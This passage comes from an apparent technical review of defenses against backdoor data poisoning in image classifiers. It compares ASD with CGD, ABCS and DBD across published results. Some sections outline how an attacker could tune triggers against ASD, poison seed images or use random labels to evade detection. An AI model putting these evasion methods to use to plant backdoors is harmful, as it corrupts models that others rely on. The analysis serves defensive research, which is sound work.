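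### Why CLB may be an exception

CLB also leaves the labels correct, yet ASD stopped it in every test. This may be because CLB applies an adversarial distortion before adding the patch, slightly changing the pixels to make a neural network misclassify the image. A distorted cat still looks like a cat to a person, but the model may classify it as a frog. The label "cat" would then have a high loss, and ASD would withhold it as it would a wrong label.

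This is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. In its favor, Gao and colleagues found that CLB can break ASD if its images get into the clean pool at the start. When they deliberately included three poisoned images among the 100 seeds, CLB succeeded 1.5% of the time, and with four it succeeded 98.9% of the time. That fits the idea that ASD normally stops CLB by withholding the labels of its images early on.

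Other results fit this explanation less well. If ASD excludes CLB's poisoned images because of their distortion, a stronger distortion should make them easier to exclude. Gao and colleagues doubled the distortion's maximum strength at three poisoning rates, and attack success fell slightly at one rate and rose slightly at the other two. But all six results were between 0% and 3.1%, so there was little room for a trend to show.

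Chen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this idea. ASD kept 86.9% of the CLB images out of the clean pool, compared with 99.3% of the SIG images, which have no adversarial distortion. In Xu and colleagues' test, CLB also succeeded 98.3% of the time against DBD, which withholds labels in much the same way. None of the groups ran ASD on the same patched images with and without the distortion, which would test the idea directly.

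The 2023 tests included only one clean-label attack, CLB, and ASD's success against it is weak evidence that ASD would stop others.

### Wrong labels that ASD missed

ASD's failures against FLIP and GCB are more surprising, because clean-image attacks work entirely through wrong labels, which ASD should be good at finding. DBD did stop both attacks in Xu and colleagues' test. FLIP succeeded 1.6% of the time against DBD and 62.2% against ASD, while GCB succeeded 6.9% of the time against DBD and 100% against ASD.

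The meta-split is the most likely cause, since DBD has no such step. It relies on poisoned images being quick to learn, but FLIP's images share no added pattern. A truck labeled "deer" looks like any other truck, so its loss may barely fall during the trial training, and ASD would then wrongly classify it as clean. Xu and colleagues found that FLIP's images tend to have a high loss even under a model trained on the poisoned labels. GCB's images had a wider range of losses, so this explanation fits them less well.

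ASD's accuracy against FLIP was 86.9%, the lowest of its eleven results in that test. Mislabeled images in the clean pool could explain this, but this is a guess because Xu and colleagues didn't report what the pool contained. Running ASD without the meta-split would be a simple check but not a good fix, because accuracy drops to about 80% without that stage.

BPP is different because it also succeeded more than 99% of the time against ABL and DBD. In BPP, WaNet and IAB, the attacker can add "noise" images, which carry a variation of the trigger but keep their correct labels. These images make the trigger harder to learn, and that could also mislead the meta-split. SSBA doesn't use them, and in Xu and colleagues' test it was less successful against ASD than the other three. But Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found no such weakness in ASD against WaNet or IAB, so noise images can't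 be the whole explanation.

### How CGD and ABCS compare

CGD first trains an ordinary model on all the data, including the poisoned images. It then computes two losses for each image's given label, one from CLIP and one from the ordinary model after five epochs. CGD treats an image as poisoned if its CLIP loss is in the highest tenth or its ordinary-model loss is in the lowest tenth. It then makes the model unlearn those images, using CLIP's predictions as a guide, and retrains it on images whose losses are far from both extremes.

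The two scores are complementary because CLIP finds wrong labels and the ordinary model finds clean-label poison, which it learns unusually fast. With both, CGD averaged 93.2% accuracy and 0.2% attack success over the eleven attacks, and no attack exceeded 0.7%. ASD averaged 91.6% accuracy and 45.7% attack success. CGD was also faster, taking 1,154 seconds compared with 7,293 for ASD. Training the ordinary model took 997 of CGD's 1,154 seconds.

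However, CGD depends on how well CLIP classifies the images. CLIP classifies about 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so this dataset favors CGD. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the standard version of CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly, and BPP succeeded 100% of the time against CGD. With a version of CLIP trained on more data, BPP's success rate fell to 2.6%. For unusual images that no public model handles well, the ten trustworthy examples per class that ASD needs may be easier to get than a suitable model.

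ABCS needs neither seed images nor CLIP. It trains a model on all the data and measures the uncertainty of the model's prediction for each image at every epoch. Uncertainty drops quickly for images with a trigger, so ABCS averages it over 40 epochs and keeps the images with the highest averages. At each epoch, ABCS also makes the model partially unlearn the uncertain images, which widens the gap in uncertainty between images with and without a trigger. ABCS then trains a new model from scratch on the selected images, which make up about 55% of CIFAR-10.

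Unlike ASD's loss, this uncertainty doesn't depend on the given label, so a correct label doesn't directly protect a poisoned example. Across the eight attacks Zhao and Wressnegger tested, ABCS averaged 94.4% accuracy and 1.8% attack success, compared with 93.2% and 8.8% for ASD. Its attack success against WaNet was also much steadier, at 0.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2.

On CIFAR-10, ABCS took about as long as ordinary training. Zhao and Wressnegger didn't time ASD, but Xu and colleagues found that it took about seven times as long as ordinary training. Zhao and Wressnegger also didn't test ABCS against SIG, CTRL, BPP, FLIP or GCB, so we can't tell from their results whether ABCS does better than ASD against those five attacks.

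## Attacks made by someone who knows the defense

Most of the attacks in those results weren't designed to beat a particular defense. An attacker who has read the ASD paper can plan better, because the paper explains how ASD chooses the images it trusts. Gao and colleagues therefore designed two adaptive attacks on their own method, meaning attacks by someone who knows which defense the victim will use. In both, the attacker has the whole dataset and knows which network the victim will train, but can't interfere once training starts.

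### Two attacks by ASD's designers

The loss-matching attack targets the meta-split by trying to make the loss on poisoned images fall as little in the trial training as the loss on clean ones. A training step lowers an image's loss less when its gradient is smaller, so the attacker trains a clean model in advance and adjusts the trigger over 200 small steps to make the poisoned images' gradients in that model as small as possible. The trigger covers the whole image and can change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 255.

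Gao and colleagues also describe a second half of this goal, making the gradients of clean images large, but the clean images in their formula carry no trigger, so adjusting the trigger can't change their gradients. An image's gradient is small mainly when the model already gives its label a high probability, so the other half of the goal is close to a search for a pattern that makes a clean model classify any picture as a cat. A dog image with such a trigger and the label "cat" would start the trial with a low loss, which could fall only a little.

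The feature-matching attack targets semi-supervised learning instead. ASD removes the label from a dog image with the trigger patch and relies on the model to guess "dog". The attacker adjusts the trigger until triggered images have, on average, nearly the same internal representation as cat images. If the model then guessed "cat", it would learn the backdoor without using the attacker's label.

The loss-matching attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against ordinary training and 1.4% of the time against ASD. The feature-matching attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against ordinary training and 1.5% against ASD. Clean accuracy with ASD stayed above 93%.

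In the appendix to their paper, Gao, Bai and colleagues also ran the loss-matching attack at four strengths against three defenses. The table shows the attack's success rate in percent.

| Largest change to a pixel value | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 99.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| Average | 74.9 | 25.4 | 1.1 |

DBD failed only at the strongest setting, and that one failure accounts for its average. ABL failed at every setting except the weakest. ABL also looks for images that a network learns quickly, so its failures show that the attack can hide poison from this kind of defense, which makes ASD's result more impressive. The top row is harder to interpret because Gao and colleagues gave the undefended success rate only for the strongest trigger, and the faintest one may not have planted much of a backdoor even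 without a defense.

### What a harder test would include

In both attacks, the attacker tuned the trigger on a separately trained model, not on ASD itself. Gao and colleagues think this is why the attacks failed. A pattern that works on one model often transfers poorly to another, and ASD's model keeps changing as its two pools change. They add that the image alterations in *MixMatch* may damage the trigger. When they tuned the trigger on a model trained with a semi-supervised loss, ASD still kept attack success below 5%. But they never adjusted the trigger in response to how ASD had sorted the poisoned images.

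ASD's own training may weaken such a trigger too. The meta-split doesn't start until epoch 90. By then the model may have trained for many epochs on triggered dogs in the polluted pool, with "dog" as the guessed label, which would teach it to ignore the trigger. Gao and colleagues didn't measure this.

Poor transfer offers little protection if the attacker can tune the trigger against ASD itself. ASD's code is public, and one run on CIFAR-10 takes under three hours. An attacker could poison a copy of the dataset, run ASD on it, record which poisoned images entered the clean pool and when, improve the trigger and try again. Ten rounds would take about 28 hours. Gao and colleagues already allow their attacker everything this requires.

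A harder test would tune the trigger on model snapshots from many epochs of several ASD runs, so that the trigger had to work as the model changed. It would also tune the trigger to fool both the meta-split and the guessed labels. A trigger that can fool only the meta-split must first survive 90 epochs of semi-supervised learning, and one that can fool only the guessed labels may still stand out in the trial training.

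The feature-matching attack could be improved, because it matches only averages. Triggered images of dogs, trucks and ships can have the same average representation as images of cats even if none of them has a representation like a cat's. Matching each image separately would be a more direct way to produce wrong guesses.

Finally, a harder test would repeat each attack. Gao and colleagues give a single success rate for each combination of attack and settings. In the later re-test of WaNet, the attack's success against ASD varied so much between runs that a reader who saw only one figure could easily have missed a failure of the defense.

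### Poisoned seed images

An attacker might also try to get poisoned images into the seed set. Gao and colleagues tested this by including up to four poisoned images among the 100 seeds. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Poisoned seeds | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | CLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
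| 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 99.9 | 5.4 | 98.9 |

ASD defended almost perfectly against Blend and CLB with three poisoned seeds but failed completely with four. Accuracy on clean images was still about 93%, so the defender would have had no warning. Gao and colleagues conclude that ASD has "certain resistance" to a few poisoned seeds, which is fair for up to three.

All four poisoned images among the 100 seeds are labeled "cat", so if each class still has ten seeds, they make up 40% of the labeled cat images the model first learns from. That can be enough to start the feedback loop in which poisoned images look cleaner at each sorting.

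It's unclear why BadNets stayed harmless. Trigger size can't be the reason, since CLB used the same 2×2 square. Gao and colleagues didn't test a fifth poisoned seed, so BadNets and WaNet might have a higher threshold.

These results rule out picking seeds from the suspect dataset without checking them. With 5% Blend poison, about a third of the images labeled "cat" are poisoned, so ten "cat" seeds drawn at random have about a 44% chance of including at least four poisoned ones. If CLB poisons a quarter of the class, the chance is about 22%.

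Checking the seeds by hand helps less against CLB than against Blend, because CLB's labels are correct and the checker would have to notice the small patch. A defender who expects clean-label poison is therefore safer taking the seeds from another source.

### Adaptive-Blend

Adaptive-Blend, an attack that was not designed for ASD, gives a more worrying result. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023) introduced it to defeat defenses that rely on poisoned and clean images forming separate groups in a model's internal representation. Like Blend, it mixes a faint picture into the whole image, but it makes the trigger less consistent during training.

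In Zhao and Wressnegger's version, the attacker cuts the trigger picture into 16 pieces and leaves out a random half of them in each poisoned image. The trigger is fainter in the training images (15% opacity) than in the test images (20%). They also set a "coverage rate" of 1, which probably means one cover sample (an image with the trigger and its correct label) for every poisoned image.

They ran both Blend and Adaptive-Blend five times on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

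| Defense | Blend | Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | 35.0 | 62.4 |
| DBD | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| HARVEY | 0.9 | 75.4 |
| ASD | 5.5 | 34.8 |
| ABCS | 0.8 | 5.7 |

Adaptive-Blend succeeded about six times as often against ASD as Blend did. The standard deviation was only 7.0 percentage points, so every run must have had a success rate above 20%. This result, unlike the one for WaNet, therefore didn't come from one or two bad runs.

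The results across defenses suggest that the meta-split is at least partly responsible. ABL and HARVEY depend on the network learning poisoned images quickly, and they did worst. DBD doesn't depend on this, and Adaptive-Blend did no better against it than Blend did. ASD's results fall in between, and it depends on quick learning only in its last stage, the meta-split.

The earlier example with the patched dog shows how this could happen. The trial training raised the model's probability of "cat" from 0.03 to 0.98, and the loss fell by 9.1. If the trigger were harder to learn and the probability rose only to 0.10, the loss would fall by about 0.8. That is less than the 0.9 drop for the half-hidden cat, so ASD would label the poisoned dog clean before the cat.

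This explanation is a guess, because Zhao and Wressnegger didn't report which images entered ASD's clean pool. DBD's good result doesn't extend to other datasets. Adaptive-Blend succeeded 80.3% of the time against DBD on GTSRB and 98.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. But plain Blend succeeded more than 99% of the time against DBD on both, so the adaptation didn't cause those failures. ASD's result is for CIFAR-10 only.

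### Whether removing labels makes poison harmless

ASD removes the labels from the polluted pool, but the model still trains on the attacker's images. Nicholas Carlini's *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) covers attacks that target unlabeled data directly. In ASD, an unlabeled image can strengthen a backdoor if the model guesses the target class for it.

A model will classify a dog image with the trigger patch as "cat" only if it has already learned the backdoor or if the trigger makes dogs look like cats. The feature-matching attack tried to find a trigger of the second kind. Clean-label poison needs neither condition, because its images show cats and "cat" is the correct label.

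Xu and colleagues argue that this is why defenses that reduce their reliance on labels struggle with clean-label attacks. In their tests, SIG and CTRL defeated both ASD and DBD, which learns its initial features without labels. Against DBD, SIG succeeded 97.5% of the time and CTRL 57.8%.

These failures fit the argument but don't prove that the unlabeled images caused them. Both defenses also train on labeled images they classify as clean, and Xu and colleagues didn't report how many of those were poisoned. A direct test would keep every poisoned image in the polluted pool throughout training. If SIG still succeeded, that would show that removing labels isn't enough.

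So images with wrong labels are reasonably safe to keep in the polluted pool, as long as the model predicts their true class. Images with correct labels may not be. ABCS avoids the problem by training its final model only on the images it has selected, but this leaves out many clean ones.

### Adaptive tests of newer defenses

Researchers who propose newer defenses have tested their own methods against other ways of hiding poison. Those results are not evidence about ASD, but the attacks would be worth trying on it.

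Zhao and Wressnegger tried to get past ABCS by putting the trigger on hard images. They ranked the clean training images by how uncertain a model remained about them and poisoned the top 5%. This made the attacks somewhat weaker against ordinary training, where WaNet succeeded only 79.1% of the time. Against ABCS, WaNet's success rate rose from 0.9% to 6.4% and Adaptive-Blend's from 5.7% to 11.7%.

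They also made the model learn the poison more slowly by giving some of the triggered images random labels instead of the target class. This also weakens the backdoor. When half of the triggered images had random labels, IAB succeeded 71.3% of the time against ordinary training and 30.0% against ABCS. When only a tenth did, the rates were 98.8% and 5.7%.

Xu and colleagues attacked CGD with versions of SIG in which they randomly masked half of the trigger, reduced its opacity, or did both. They also mixed features of two classes in one image and labeled it as a third to try to confuse CLIP. None of these attacks succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against an adaptive attack. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) considered attackers who know about their defense, which traps the backdoor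 in a removable side branch of the network.

Random labels look like the most promising of these ideas for attacking ASD. They would make the link between trigger and target class less consistent, so the trial training would reduce the loss on poisoned images less, and more of them could enter the clean pool in stage 3. Putting the trigger on hard images seems less likely to work. A hard picture of a dog labeled "cat" still has the wrong label, and although the model might fail to guess "dog", it would have little reason to guess "cat" in particular. The trigger would also be no harder to learn.
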